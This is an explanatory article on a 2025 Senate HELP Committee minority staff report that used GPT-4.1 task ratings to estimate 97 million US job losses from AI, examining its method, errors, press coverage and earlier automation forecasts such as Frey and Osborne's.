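# The US Senate Staff Report Predicting That AI Could Eliminate Nearly 100 Million Jobs

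## What the report is and what it says

*The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* is a 25-page report on artificial intelligence and jobs by the Democratic staff of the US Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP). The staff wrote it for Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who sits with the Democrats and is the committee's ranking member, the most senior member on the minority side. Sanders released it on 6 October 2025, the date on its title page. Some accounts date it to June 2026, but no separate June report with these figures is known.

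The staff predicted that AI and automation could replace 97 million American jobs within ten years. They got the number by asking one of OpenAI's language models to rate how far machines could take over the tasks in each occupation. For scale, US payrolls held about 159.6 million jobs in September 2025, according to FRED's *All Employees, Total Nonfarm*, a series in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's online database. The prediction therefore covers roughly six jobs in ten. (The match is loose, because the staff worked from 2023 headcounts and the payroll series leaves out farm workers and many of the self-employed.)

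### Whose report it is

The title page reads "Minority Staff Report", which means the report comes from the staff of the party that doesn't control the committee. Each party on a congressional committee has its own staff, and the minority's staff can publish a report under the committee's letterhead without a vote or the majority's agreement. Such a report is not a finding of the committee or the Senate. Both parties produce them, usually to make the case for legislation, and this one ends with a long list of bills and reforms, including a 32-hour workweek and a tax on robots.

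The Senate staff report is a different kind of document from a projection by the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the Labor Department agency that counts jobs. BLS economists publish ten-year employment projections on a regular schedule, using a published method, whichever party holds power. They estimate how many people each occupation will employ at the end of the decade, so their projections can show gains as well as losses.

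No agency like the BLS stands behind the number, though a reader who sees the words "government report" could reasonably assume that one does. The staff took their occupations and tasks from O*NET, the Labor Department's database of what people do at work, and their headcounts from the BLS. They then used the language model to estimate job losses from those federal data. The staff's authorship doesn't make the estimate wrong, but the estimate is only as reliable as that last step.

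### The prediction and its caveats

The staff printed results for the 20 occupations with the largest predicted losses. Sanders and the press quoted these five most often:

| Occupation | Jobs replaced over ten years | Share of the occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-food and counter workers | 3,310,372 | 89% |
| Teaching assistants (except special education) | 896,576 | 65% |
| Accountants and auditors | 992,214 | 64% |
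| Heavy and tractor-trailer truck drivers | 1,031,940 | 47% |
| Registered nurses | 1,309,563 | 40% |

The report gives figures down to the single job, but the staff didn't claim that level of precision. "The reality is no one knows exactly what will happen," they wrote, citing uncertainty about what AI can do, how it will affect the rest of the economy and how governments and markets will respond. They conceded that the analysis has all the "inherent limitations of ChatGPT" and described the result as "one potential future", in which corporations push ahead aggressively. The 20 occupations listed in the report account for about 32 million of the 97 million jobs. The rest are in occupations whose individual results the report doesn't give.

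Sanders was less guarded in *AI must benefit everyone, not just a handful of billionaires*, an op-ed that Fox News ran on the day of the release. He listed the five shares above and added, "I am afraid it may be an underestimate." In support, he cited Jim Farley, the chief executive of Ford, who had predicted that AI could eliminate half of US white-collar jobs within a decade, and Elon Musk, who had said that probably nobody would have a job. The press release from Sanders' office, *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers*, gave the total as "up to 97 million".

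On a single day, the same number appeared as an estimate, a ceiling and a possible floor. The staff published one total with no range, so nothing in their work supports treating it as a ceiling or a floor.

### What "replace" means

The staff wrote interchangeably of jobs "replaced", employees "displaced" and "job losses", though these mean different things. Much of the argument over the 97 million figure depends on those differences.

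A task is one of the activities that make up an occupation, such as a nurse recording a patient's vital signs. Exposure is the degree to which AI could do or speed up an occupation's tasks. A bookkeeper who spends the day matching invoices to payments has high exposure because software can do the matching, but this does not necessarily mean the bookkeeper will lose the job.

The effect on workers depends partly on how the employer uses the machine. In automation, the machine does a task in place of a worker, as when a touchscreen kiosk takes burger orders instead of a cashier. In augmentation, it helps the worker do the task, as when a program drafts replies for a customer service agent, who decides what to send. Displacement means that a worker loses a job because a machine does the work. A restaurant that installs kiosks and lets the cashier go has displaced the cashier. If it moves the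 cashier to the kitchen instead, it has automated a task without displacing anyone. In a related point about the staff's method, Mark Sullivan of Fast Company observed in *The US could lose 100 million jobs in the next 10 years* (2025) that a task that fills only a tenth of a worker's time may resist automation and save the whole job.

Gross job loss counts every job eliminated, while net job loss subtracts the jobs created. If a freight company eliminates 100 driving jobs and hires 30 people to monitor and repair its driverless trucks, the gross loss is 100 and the net loss is 70.

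The 97 million is a gross figure. The staff added up losses across occupations and subtracted nothing for new work, as Sullivan also noticed. They argued that new work might not help because "artificial labor", their name for AI and automation used as a workforce, could fill the new jobs too. A factory worker can't retrain as a programmer if a machine also takes the programming job. The argument is serious, but the calculation includes no estimate of how many new jobs would appear or whether people or machines would do them.

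*Bernie Sanders’ Worker Dystopia*, a hostile review by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, cites the BLS in putting the share of US workers who lose their jobs each year to downsizing or closures at around 6%. On a payroll of 160 million, that is about 9.6 million people a year, or 96 million over a decade, almost exactly the staff's total. The totals aren't equivalent, because ordinary turnover counts some people more than once and most of those people find other work, whereas the staff had in mind positions that disappear. Still, a gross loss of nearly 100 million jobs is compatible with either mass unemployment or a fairly normal labor market.

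### Wages, profits and corporate power

The report opens with a chart of labor productivity, after-tax corporate profits and the average worker's real pay since 1973, followed by its forecast. By the staff's figures, productivity has risen 150% over that period and profits more than 370%, while real pay has fallen by nearly $30 a week. The staff concluded that the gains from technology went almost entirely to those at the top, and they expect the gains from AI to go the same way unless Congress intervenes.

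The staff attributed this to workers' loss of power to their employers. Union membership fell from more than 34% of workers in 1945 to 9% in 2024, and chief executives now make over 330 times what their average worker makes, up from 27 times in the 1970s. The staff also cited research by economists at MIT and Boston University, who traced 50% to 70% of the changes in the US wage structure over four decades to the falling relative pay of workers who did routine tasks in fast-automating industries. To show what employers want from AI, the staff quoted companies directly. The self-driving truck company Aurora tells investors that a driverless truck means "no workers compensation", and the startup Artisan advertises with the slogan "stop hiring humans". The staff set such statements beside layoffs at Amazon, Walmart and other large firms, and accused the Trump administration of handing AI policy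 to industry insiders. They wrote that the outcome is not inevitable and that workers should have a share in the choices executives now make.

ITIF attacked the chart first, for comparing total profits with average wages. The objection is correct. If a country's population doubled and nothing else changed, its total profits would double, its average pay would stay the same, and a chart like this one would show workers falling far behind. The wage line also has quirks. The staff used FRED's *Average Weekly Earnings of Production and Nonsupervisory Employees, Total Private*, which includes nurses, lawyers and even physicians but not managers. Because it measures weekly pay, it can also fall when people work fewer hours, even if their hourly rate doesn't.

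But ITIF's own comparison is worse than the one it attacked, because its wage figure includes inflation and the staff's profit figure doesn't. ITIF wrote that total wages rose 649% from 1982 to 2025, "more than the total profits increased", which the staff had put at 370%. According to FRED's *Corporate Business; Corporate Profits After Tax Excluding IVA and CCAdj, Transactions*, after-tax profits rose from $100 billion in 1973 to $3,470 billion in 2025, or about 3,350%, before adjusting for inflation, so the staff must have adjusted for it to get 370%. ITIF's wage figure appears to come from FRED's *Total wages and salaries, BLS*, which isn't adjusted for inflation and begins in 1982, the year ITIF called the earliest available.

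Before adjusting for inflation, profits rose about 1,840% from 1982 to 2025, while wages rose 649% by ITIF's figure. Starting in 1982 exaggerates the difference because profits were unusually low that year. But from 1994, when profits had already more than doubled from that low, they still rose about 690%, compared with about 265% for total wages. Profits therefore grew faster than wages, but the staff's chart overstates the gap and ITIF's correction mistakenly eliminates it.

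ITIF's stronger argument is that domestic profit rates were about the same in the late 2010s as in the 1970s. Rising prices and population don't inflate a rate, so this comparison avoids both errors. But it leaves out the years since. After-tax profits grew by another two-thirds between 2019 and 2025, and wages fell from 44.5% of gross domestic income in 2020 to 42.7% in 2024, according to FRED's *Shares of gross domestic income*. Four years that begin in a pandemic are weak evidence of a trend, but they favor the staff's argument.

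The dispute over the chart reflects a disagreement about competition. ITIF holds that competition forces firms to pass on the savings from new machines as lower prices or higher wages, and that people spend that money on other things, which creates work elsewhere. The staff think that workers get a share of the savings only when they have the power to demand one. The chart bears on who would gain if the prediction came true, but it was not used to calculate the 97 million figure, so neither view can confirm or refute that figure.

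### How the press carried it

Axios published the story as an exclusive, headlined *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds*. The headline included "could" and identified the report as Democratic, two points that later coverage blurred. The article also gave the Republican reply that heavy regulation could hand China an advantage. Sanders took his case to Fox News, a right-leaning outlet that, as Sullivan noted, has traditionally portrayed him as far left. Other critics soon joined ITIF. The Lexington Institute's *Senator Sanders’ Doom Campaign on AI and Jobs* dismissed the prediction as lacking any real-world evidence and accused Sanders of using fear to promote a socialist agenda.

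As the story spread, news outlets often left out that Democratic staff had written the report. GlobeSt's *AI Automation Threatens Decades of Workforce Stability* (2025) attributed the estimate to "the Senate report" and "the committee's analysis". A local Fox station's *Senate report warns AI could eliminate 100M American jobs in next decade* credited Democratic staffers in its text but not in its headline. The station, FOX 29, also said the analysis had examined 20 major sectors and found 15 that could lose more than half their positions. Those 20 were occupations, not sectors, and the staff printed them because they had the biggest losses among the 774 occupations with task data, so the 15 don't represent the economy as a whole. FOX 29 also quoted Sanders as warning against a world "where machines make all the money", but those words aren't in the version of the op-ed that his office posted.

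The Daily Beast's *Bernie Sanders Warns AI Could Eliminate More Than 100M Jobs* overstated the report's estimate in its headline but gave it correctly as "nearly 100 million" in its first sentence.

Most headlines kept the word "could", but some of the text below them was more certain. Fortune's *100 million jobs could be wiped out from the U.S. alone* (Fore, 2025) included a photo caption describing nursing and fast-food jobs as "set to get slashed". Sullivan doubted that ChatGPT could forecast any of this, but still wrote that the report estimates AI "will automate away" the jobs. Tech.co's *AI Could Eliminate 100 Million US Jobs Within a Decade* used the firmest wording and also called the document a "government report". Its summary said that 65% of teaching assistants "will lose their jobs", whereas the senator's press release had said that workers "could lose their jobs".

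## How ChatGPT's ratings became 97 million lost jobs

The minority staff of the Senate HELP Committee explained their calculation in two paragraphs. They began with a list of 867 occupations from O*NET and found 15,638 detailed tasks for 774 of them. Of these tasks, 11,905 are core tasks, which are central to the occupation, and 3,733 are supplemental. The staff then asked GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had released that April, what AI could do with each task in the next ten years. They counted automated machines as well as chatbots as AI, which is why jobs such as truck driving appear so high in the results.

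The model chose one of four answers for each task: machines could not automate it, could automate it with a human in the loop (usually a person who supervises the machine or approves its work), could automate it partially, or could automate it fully. The staff combined the answers into an automation score for each occupation, counting core tasks twice as heavily as supplemental ones. They converted the score into a percentage of workers displaced, multiplied that by the number of people in the occupation in 2023, and added up the results across occupations.

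As a formula:

$$S = \frac{2\sum_{\text{core}} v + \sum_{\text{supplemental}} v}{2N_{\text{core}} + N_{\text{supplemental}}} \qquad\qquad \text{jobs lost} = \sum_{\text{occupations}} g(S) \times E$$

Here *v* is the value of the class that GPT-4.1 chose for a task, *N* is the number of tasks, and *S* is the occupation's automation score. The rule *g* turns the score into a share of workers displaced, and *E* is employment in 2023.

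The task lists and headcounts are public, but the staff didn't publish *v* or *g*, so a reader can't tell from their description how much a "partially" automated task counts or how they converted scores into lost jobs. They didn't publish the prompt either, so nobody outside the office knows whether they told the model how to distinguish "partially" from "fully".

### Why the missing steps matter

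Suppose an occupation has 100,000 workers, six core tasks and four supplemental ones, and GPT-4.1 has rated all ten. The last three columns show different values the staff could have given those ratings.

| GPT-4.1's rating | Core tasks | Supplemental tasks | Even steps | Only full automation counts | Any automation counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not automatable | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Human in the loop | 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
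| Partial | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Full | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Occupation's score | | | 42% | 19% | 69% |

Core tasks count double, so the total weight is 16. If the rating levels are evenly spaced, the core tasks contribute 4⅔ and the supplemental tasks 2, for a score of 6⅔ out of 16, or 42%. If only full automation counts, the score is 3 out of 16. If any automation counts, it's 11 out of 16. The same ten ratings can therefore produce an estimate of 19,000, 42,000 or 69,000 lost jobs.

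The estimate depends just as much on how the report converts scores into layoffs. Employers might keep everyone until machines can do at least half the work, in which case an occupation with a score of 42% would lose no jobs.

### Working back from the published results

Most of the missing steps can be recovered from the 20 occupations in the staff's table. Dividing each loss by its rounded percentage gives the approximate number of workers, about 3.27 million registered nurses (1,309,563 at 40%) and 2.2 million truck drivers (1,031,940 at 47%). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the most job growth* lists 3,300,100 nurses and 2,211,300 truck drivers for 2023, so the staff evidently used the official counts. Dividing the losses by those counts gives simple fractions. For example, the staff's figure for truck drivers is exactly seven-fifteenths of 2,211,300.

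| Occupation | Workers in 2023 | Jobs replaced | Share replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-food and counter workers | 3,734,100 | 3,310,372 | 125/141 (89%) |
| Laborers and hand freight movers | 3,004,800 | 2,441,400 | 13/16 (81%) |
| Accountants and auditors | 1,562,000 | 992,214 | 101/159 (64%) |
| Software developers | 1,692,100 | 920,265 | 31/57 (54%) |
| Heavy and tractor-trailer truck drivers | 2,211,300 | 1,031,940 | 7/15 (47%) |
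| Registered nurses | 3,300,100 | 1,309,563 | 25/63 (40%) |

The fractions come from the task lists. O*NET's page for *Heavy and Tractor-Trailer Truck Drivers* lists 21 core tasks and 8 supplemental ones, with a total weight of 50. A score of 7/15 means their weighted values add up to 23⅓ out of 50, which is possible with values in thirds but not in halves, quarters or tenths. Since there are four classes, the natural values are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the even steps in the example above. The staff also seem to have used the score directly as the share of workers displaced, so an occupation with a score of 47% loses 47% of its workers.

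This is an inference, and the staff could have ranked the two middle classes the other way around. But if it's right, "jobs replaced" includes a lot of work that GPT-4.1 rated as still needing people. An occupation would lose a third of its workers if every task needed a human in the loop, and two-thirds if machines could do every task only partially.

If GPT-4.1 had put every nursing task in the human-in-the-loop class, the formula would still have predicted the loss of 1.1 million nursing jobs, most of the 1.3 million that the staff predicted. Fewer nurses might be needed if each could look after more patients by supervising machines. But the one-third weight for that class comes from spacing four classes evenly between 0 and 1, not from evidence about how many nurses such machines would displace.

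Of the 20 occupations in the staff's table, 14 have shares below two-thirds, including nurses, truck drivers, accountants and software developers. GPT-4.1 could have produced all 14 results without rating any task as fully automatable. It may have rated many that way, but the staff didn't publish the task ratings. To reach 89% for fast-food workers, however, it must have rated about two-thirds of their work, by weight, as fully automatable.

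The 97 million total is about 58% of the 167.8 million jobs that the BLS counted in 2023. The predicted loss is probably a somewhat higher share of the jobs that GPT-4.1 rated, because 93 of the 867 occupations had no detailed tasks. Nobody can check the 64.7 million predicted losses outside the staff's table this way.

### Workers counted twice

The same arithmetic reveals a mistake in the staff's table, where home health aides lose 1,574,601 jobs, or 40%, and personal care aides lose 973,098, or 25%. Each row implies about 3.9 million workers, for a total of nearly 8 million, but the country had about half that many.

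The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a single headcount for both occupations combined, which was 3,961,900 in 2023. The staff applied the whole headcount to each occupation, so they counted every aide twice. They calculated a loss of 1,574,601 jobs for one occupation (31/78 of the headcount) and 973,098 for the other (14/57). Counting each aide once would give a loss between those two figures, depending on how many aides belong to each occupation, instead of the 2.5 million in the table.

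Teaching assistants are probably a second case. The staff's row covers assistants "except special education". But according to *Data sources for Teaching Assistants, Special Education*, a page on the Labor Department-sponsored careers site My Next Move, the BLS projections for special-education assistants come from a combined group of all teaching assistants below college level. The site uses the same group for the assistants in the staff's row.

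The staff's estimate of 896,576 lost jobs fits a headcount of 1,389,200. That is between O*NET's figures for the combined group, which are 1,298,900 workers in 2022 (on the *Teaching Assistants, All Other* page) and 1,422,800 in 2024 (under *Massachusetts Employment Trends*). So the row seems to include the special-education assistants that its title excludes. If the staff also calculated a separate loss for them, they counted those workers twice, but the 20 rows they published don't include one.

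Correcting these errors would lower the total by at most about 2.5 million jobs, leaving more than 94 million. The errors suggest that nobody compared the finished table with the federal headcounts behind it. The staff may have made the same mistake in some of the 754 occupations they didn't publish.

### From a share of tasks to a share of workers

The day after the release, Pethokoukis (2025), in *Bernie Sanders' misguided AI jobs panic*, accused the staff of confusing tasks with workers. He wrote that if machines could do 60% to 70% of a job's tasks, the staff assumed that 60% to 70% of the workers would lose their jobs. He added that the method was unclear on this point and that he could be wrong. The fractions suggest that he was right and even slightly understated the problem, because a task can add to the losses when machines can do only part of it.

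Treating the two shares as equal has some logic. If machines took over 40% of the work on a hospital ward with ten nurses, six nurses could in principle do the rest. But the 40% would have to be a share of the hours worked, and the ward would have to be able to divide the remaining work among six people, which is hard if it needs a certain number of nurses at the bedside at all times. Demand for nursing would also have to be no higher than before, an assumption that economists treat very differently in their models.

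The staff's score counts tasks on a list rather than hours of work, and some of the tasks are tiny. Only three of the truck driver's 29 tasks are driving: driving the truck, driving it to weigh stations and maneuvering it into loading bays. Together they carry 6 of the 50 points of weight, or 12%. "Remove debris from loaded trailers" counts as much as driving the truck. The score could have been as high as 88% even if GPT-4.1 had predicted that trucks would never drive themselves. If it had predicted that trucks would do all their own driving within ten years but nothing else about the job would change, the score would have been 12%. The 47% figure for truck drivers therefore depends mostly on tasks other than driving.

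The weights for teaching assistants are just as odd. For *Teaching Assistants, Preschool, Elementary, Middle, and Secondary School, Except Special Education*, O*NET lists both supervising children and laminating teaching materials as core tasks, so each counts twice as much as grading homework, which is supplemental. A school that automated the laminating would still need the same number of assistants.

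The staff also asked GPT-4.1 what machines *could* do and then counted the answer as jobs lost. Before those jobs are lost, an employer has to decide that the machine is worth buying, pay for it, get it working and let people go. The formula has no term for these steps, though the unpublished prompt may account for them. The staff's caveat about aggressive corporations partly addresses this omission, but even an aggressive company doesn't buy a machine that costs more than the worker.

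Pethokoukis also uploaded the staff report to ChatGPT and asked whether the report's methodology was sound. The answer was harsh, but it isn't good evidence about the report if ChatGPT's answers aren't good evidence about the labor market.

### What a language model can know about jobs

ITIF raised a more basic objection, asking "What the heck does ChatGPT know about this?" But its review misdescribed the method. The Labor Department database supplied the tasks and divided them into core and supplemental, and GPT-4.1 supplied the ratings. ITIF said the staff had used a Labor Department ranking of tasks by complexity and assumed that machines would take over the simplest ones first. The results don't fit that description either, since the report has software developers losing 54% of their jobs and personal care aides only 25%.

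GPT-4.1 has no data about 2035, but its training text included years of articles and papers about which jobs AI will take. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) warn in *Nine Raters, One Index* that a model's ratings may partly repeat what people already believe about AI. Asking several models for ratings wouldn't expose the problem, because they were trained on much of the same text and could all make the same mistake.

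Some evidence suggests that such ratings contain real information. Henseke and colleagues report that in the OpenAI study whose approach the staff adapted, the model agreed with human raters on 66% of 2,087 work activities. They also compared their own ratings with a survey of British workers. Given one worker who used AI and one who didn't, the AI user had the higher rating 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This comparison doesn't show whether the ratings can predict who will lose a job to AI.

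*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares language models' judgments with those of workers. Workers experienced in a set of tasks judged AI-written attempts at them, and the models then judged the same attempts. The models were better at ranking the attempts than at rating how good each one was in absolute terms.

The same weakness appears when researchers compare one model with another. It is serious for the staff's calculation because the 97 million figure depends on the absolute level of every score, whereas Congress could use a ranking to see which workers to worry about first.

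### How much the answer depends on the model

Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, had three leading models rate identical tasks using the OpenAI study's rubric. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest (0.51 versus 0.14, according to *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, 2026), and agreement on individual tasks fell as low as 57%. Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed and Gemini 2.5 rated them much lower, according to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*. Accountants lose 64% of their jobs in the staff's table.

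If someone used those averages the way the staff used GPT-4.1's scores and applied them to all 167.8 million jobs, the lowest would give a prediction of about 23 million lost jobs and the highest about 86 million, a difference of more than 60 million from the choice of model alone. This is only a rough illustration, because the rubric measures exposure to language models, not to ten years of progress in every kind of machine.

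Henseke and colleagues found an even wider spread when nine models rated the same 44 work activities in 25 groups of British occupations. The share of jobs scoring above one-half ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model. The models' rankings were much more consistent, with correlations between pairs of models from 0.74 to 0.92 (1 would mean an identical order).

Yin disagrees about the rankings and told Northwestern that they "barely correlate". The form of the question may explain part of the difference. Yin and colleagues' rubric puts each task in a single class, whereas Henseke and colleagues asked for the probability of each class. When Henseke and colleagues gave one model both versions, its two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.57, lower than the correlation between any two of the nine models. The staff asked for a single class, so their ratings may also be less stable.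 Still, the ratings from the models compared in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* correlated at 0.87 to 0.90 on individual tasks under that paper's rubric, so models don't always disagree.

Newer models also tend to give higher ratings. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) found that eight models ranked tasks fairly similarly but differed more in their scores, with older models scoring about 0.1 lower than their successors. If every score in the staff's calculation rose by 0.1, the total would rise by up to 17 million jobs. A similar exercise with a current model could easily produce a figure above 97 million, which would seem to confirm Sanders' fear that the original is too low, even if only the model had changed.

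### How much it depends on the prompt

A model's ratings change little when it is asked the same question again. In *The Delegation Divide* (2026), two Claude models rated how far people could delegate tasks to AI agents, then rated a sample of 100 tasks a second time. Agreement between the two rounds was 0.97 for one model and 0.88 for the other, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. If the staff had run GPT-4.1 a second time, they would probably have got close to 97 million again. But that wouldn't show the figure was right, because a model can repeat the same error.

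Small changes in how the researchers prompted the model made a much bigger difference. When they submitted tasks in batches of 25 instead of one at a time, agreement with the original ratings fell to 0.60 and 0.56, and they abandoned batching. Restoring the software's default instructions, which describe the model as a coding agent with tools and are unrelated to the tasks, raised the average rating by 23%, from 1.33 to 1.64. With 15,638 tasks to get through, the Senate staff had reason to use batches, but they didn't say whether they did.

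The estimate also depends on how each class is defined. Henseke and colleagues first counted a task as exposed if AI could save a quarter of the time it takes, then raised the threshold to half. The share of jobs scoring above one-half fell from 29% to 4%, while the ranking of jobs barely changed. The staff published no such threshold for their classes. "Partially automated" could mean that a machine does a tenth of the task or nine-tenths of it, and under the apparent scoring both would count as two-thirds of a full task.

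Some researchers now give the model evidence to work from. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) describes a system that retrieves relevant documents before rating each task. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) compares a prompt that supplies news reports and survey data about the job with one that supplies neither. The staff don't mention giving GPT-4.1 any such evidence, so it apparently relied on its training alone to rate jobs across the whole US economy.

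Yin and colleagues recommend that anyone who uses these scores report results from several models. Yin pointed out in IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* that a policymaker might use such an estimate to decide where to send scarce training money. The staff could easily have followed the recommendation, since a language model can answer 15,638 short questions with little computation. They would then have had a range of estimates to publish, and it would probably have been very wide.

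Using several models still wouldn't settle the matter, because these studies tested models on an easier question than the staff's. The studies mostly concern what language models and similar software can do now, while the staff asked about every kind of machine over ten years. That changes which jobs rank highest. All nine models in Henseke and colleagues' study ranked physical strength and stamina last among the 44 activities for exposure to generative AI. In the staff's table, people who move freight by hand lose 81% of their jobs, a much larger share than software developers lose. Robots might justify that order, but the fairly consistent way models rank office work is very little evidence that GPT-4.1 can forecast warehouse robots in 2035.

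## Other ratings of jobs and how earlier predictions turned out

Twelve years before the Senate staff report, the Oxford academics Frey and Osborne (2013) estimated in *The Future of Employment* that computers put about 47% of US employment at risk. Other researchers had cited the paper more than 4,100 times by August 2019, and governments and consultants applied its scores to dozens of other countries. Unlike the staff's estimate of 97 million jobs, this prediction is old enough to compare with what happened.

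### How Frey and Osborne got 47%

They began with a workshop at Oxford in early 2013, where machine-learning experts considered 70 occupations. For each one, the experts answered yes or no to whether state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do the whole job, given enough data. According to Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, the experts answered yes for 37 occupations, including accountants, fast-food cooks and delivery drivers, and no for the other 33, including registered nurses.

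To score the remaining occupations, Frey and Osborne picked nine characteristics from O*NET, such as originality, persuasion and manual dexterity, that they thought would make a job harder to automate. They trained a statistical model to reproduce the experts' answers from those characteristics, then used it to give each of 702 occupations a probability of full automation. They counted all workers in an occupation as high-risk if it scored 70% or more, and none if it scored less.

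The share of workers counted as high risk depends heavily on that cutoff. Coelli and Borland, economists at the University of Melbourne, found that the share would be 64% with a cutoff of 50% and 31% with a cutoff of 90%.

The experts' answers were also questionable. They judged accountants fully automatable, although O*NET's task list for accountants includes interviewing workers and conferring with company officials. *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence*, published by the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, points out that the experts judged that machines could not replace restaurant servers, but the model gave servers a 94% chance of automation. Frey and Osborne had chosen the 70 occupations whose labels they felt most sure of, and argued that this reduced bias. The Forum replied that choosing cases on which everyone agrees does not reduce bias,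 because the experts could all be wrong in the same direction.

Frey and Osborne didn't present the 47% as a forecast of layoffs. In the 2017 version of the paper, they wrote, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated," though they also wrote that machines would probably replace workers in the high-probability occupations "relatively soon". The Senate staff, by contrast, used ratings to estimate the number of jobs lost.

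ITIF's review of the staff report treats its method as the same as Frey and Osborne's. Both methods have the weakness of relying on someone's opinion of what machines can do, but they count jobs differently. Frey and Osborne counted either all the jobs in an occupation or none of them, and registered nurses added nothing to their 47%. The staff counted a share of the jobs in every occupation, so their total of 97 million includes 1.3 million nursing jobs.

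### Why 47% became 9%

Three economists, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, objected that people with the same job title do different work. One bookkeeper may enter invoices all day, while another spends half the day on the phone with clients. They used an international survey in which workers reported their own tasks, estimated how those tasks related to Frey and Osborne's probabilities, and calculated a new probability for each worker rather than for each occupation. Only 9% of US jobs were at high risk by this method.

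Coelli and Borland argue that the drop has little to do with differences between workers in the same occupation, though people often cite it as good news about the variety of human work. They attribute it to the survey data, which sorted workers into just 39 broad occupation groups and covered a limited set of tasks, blurring differences between occupations that Frey and Osborne had kept separate.

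When data can't distinguish between occupations, the share of workers rated high-risk can fall even if each occupation's estimated chance of automation stays the same. Suppose half the workers in a group are in an occupation with a 95% chance of automation and half are in one with a 35% chance. Frey and Osborne, who set the cutoff for high risk at 70%, would put half the group above it. If the data can't distinguish the two occupations, every worker gets a score of about 65% and the share at high risk falls to zero.

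Rinehart (2025), in *Senator Sanders’ AI Report Ignores the Data on AI and Inequality*, cited the drop from 47% to 9% to criticize the staff report, although he credited the lower estimate to the accounting firm PwC. He is right that changing the method can greatly change such an estimate. But the staff's estimate doesn't have this particular weakness, because the formula they appear to have used has no cutoff. Averaging the scores of two equally large occupations would not change the staff's total.

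### What happened to the jobs

Critics often cite tax preparation. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) notes that Frey and Osborne gave accounting, bookkeeping, payroll and tax preparation at least a 97% chance of computerization. But employment in this group grew by 19% in the seven years after their 2017 paper, and it doubled from 0.6 million in 1990 to 1.2 million in 2024.

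The example is weaker than it looks. The country had 1.56 million accountants and auditors alone in 2023, so the 1.2 million appears to be the number of people who work for firms that sell these services, whatever their occupation. It would exclude bookkeepers employed by hospitals and builders, whose numbers could have fallen without affecting the figure.

ITIF's *Oops* (2022) reported that employment of insurance underwriters, which it said had the highest risk on the list, grew 16.4% from 2013 to 2021. Employment of recreational therapists, which it said had the lowest, fell 8.9%. With 702 occupations to choose from, a critic could find striking examples for almost any conclusion. ITIF also calculated the correlation across the whole list and found that riskier occupations tended to do worse, but only modestly, at 0.26 on a scale where 1 would be a perfect match. ITIF's review of the Senate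 staff report three years later repeated both examples but left out the correlation.

Coelli and Borland ran the fuller test, comparing the ratings with employment changes in 701 occupations from 2013 to 2018 to see whether occupations with higher ratings had grown more slowly than the rest. They didn't test whether 47% of jobs had disappeared. That would have been unfair, because only five years had passed and the 47% estimate left out every other influence on employment.

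Employment grew slightly more slowly in the high-risk occupations, by about 7.4% compared with 10.9% in the others, but the difference could be due to chance. The pattern was clearer when the comparison used the full range of probabilities instead of the cutoff. An occupation rated 100% grew 6.6 percentage points less than one rated zero. But the ratings explained only 2.4% of the variation in growth.

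Even that small success could be explained by an older classification, in which economists sort jobs by whether the work is routine and whether it is mental or manual. Once Coelli and Borland took this classification into account, Frey and Osborne's ratings added nothing they could detect. Routine office jobs, one of the four groups, had grown by about 1%, and the other three groups by 11% or 12%. One of the ratings' worst errors was for personal care aides. Frey and Osborne put them at high risk, but their numbers nearly doubled, from 1.14 million to more than 2 million.

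*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compared earlier predictions with employment changes in 70 occupations from 2019 to 2024. Employment fell by an average of 3% in the high-risk occupations and 6% in the moderate-risk ones, and rose by 8% in the low-risk ones. Some high-risk predictions were accurate, with the number of telemarketers falling by 51% and switchboard operators by 47%.

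These averages give every occupation equal weight, regardless of its size, so a single outlier can distort them. Employment of fashion models, who had a 98% risk, rose 131%. Without them, the high-risk group's average would be about −6%, the same as the moderate group's. The 70 occupations also don't represent the whole economy, because they come from lists of the jobs that Microsoft's researchers rated most and least suited to AI.

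The ratings therefore helped somewhat in predicting which jobs would do worse, but revealed almost nothing about how many would disappear. Total US employment grew by 10.9% from 2015 to 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026). That growth doesn't refute claims about what machines could do in principle, but it counts against using such claims to predict how many jobs will be lost, as the Senate staff did.

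### What the 2013 ratings missed

Frey and Osborne expected three obstacles to automation: handling objects in cluttered places, creativity, and dealing with people. Broady and colleagues argue that language models have since overcome much of the second and part of the third. Frey and Osborne gave writers and authors a 4% chance of automation and editors 6%. Both now rank among the occupations whose work people most often bring to Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. Interpreters and translators, whom Frey and Osborne rated at 38%, have the highest Copilot score of all 70 occupations.

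The 2013 ratings are a poor guide to how many jobs would disappear, and they classed as safe some work that software can now do. Underwriters fared better than their rating suggested, but that gives writers little reason for comfort, because writing was among the jobs rated safe.

The record so far offers little direct evidence on language models. In Broady and colleagues' data, employment grew 4% between 2019 and 2024 in the occupations with the highest Copilot scores and fell about 1% in those with the lowest. But OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November 2022, and the pandemic disrupted employment in the earlier years. Payroll records since then are better for detecting any effect.

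### From automation to exposure

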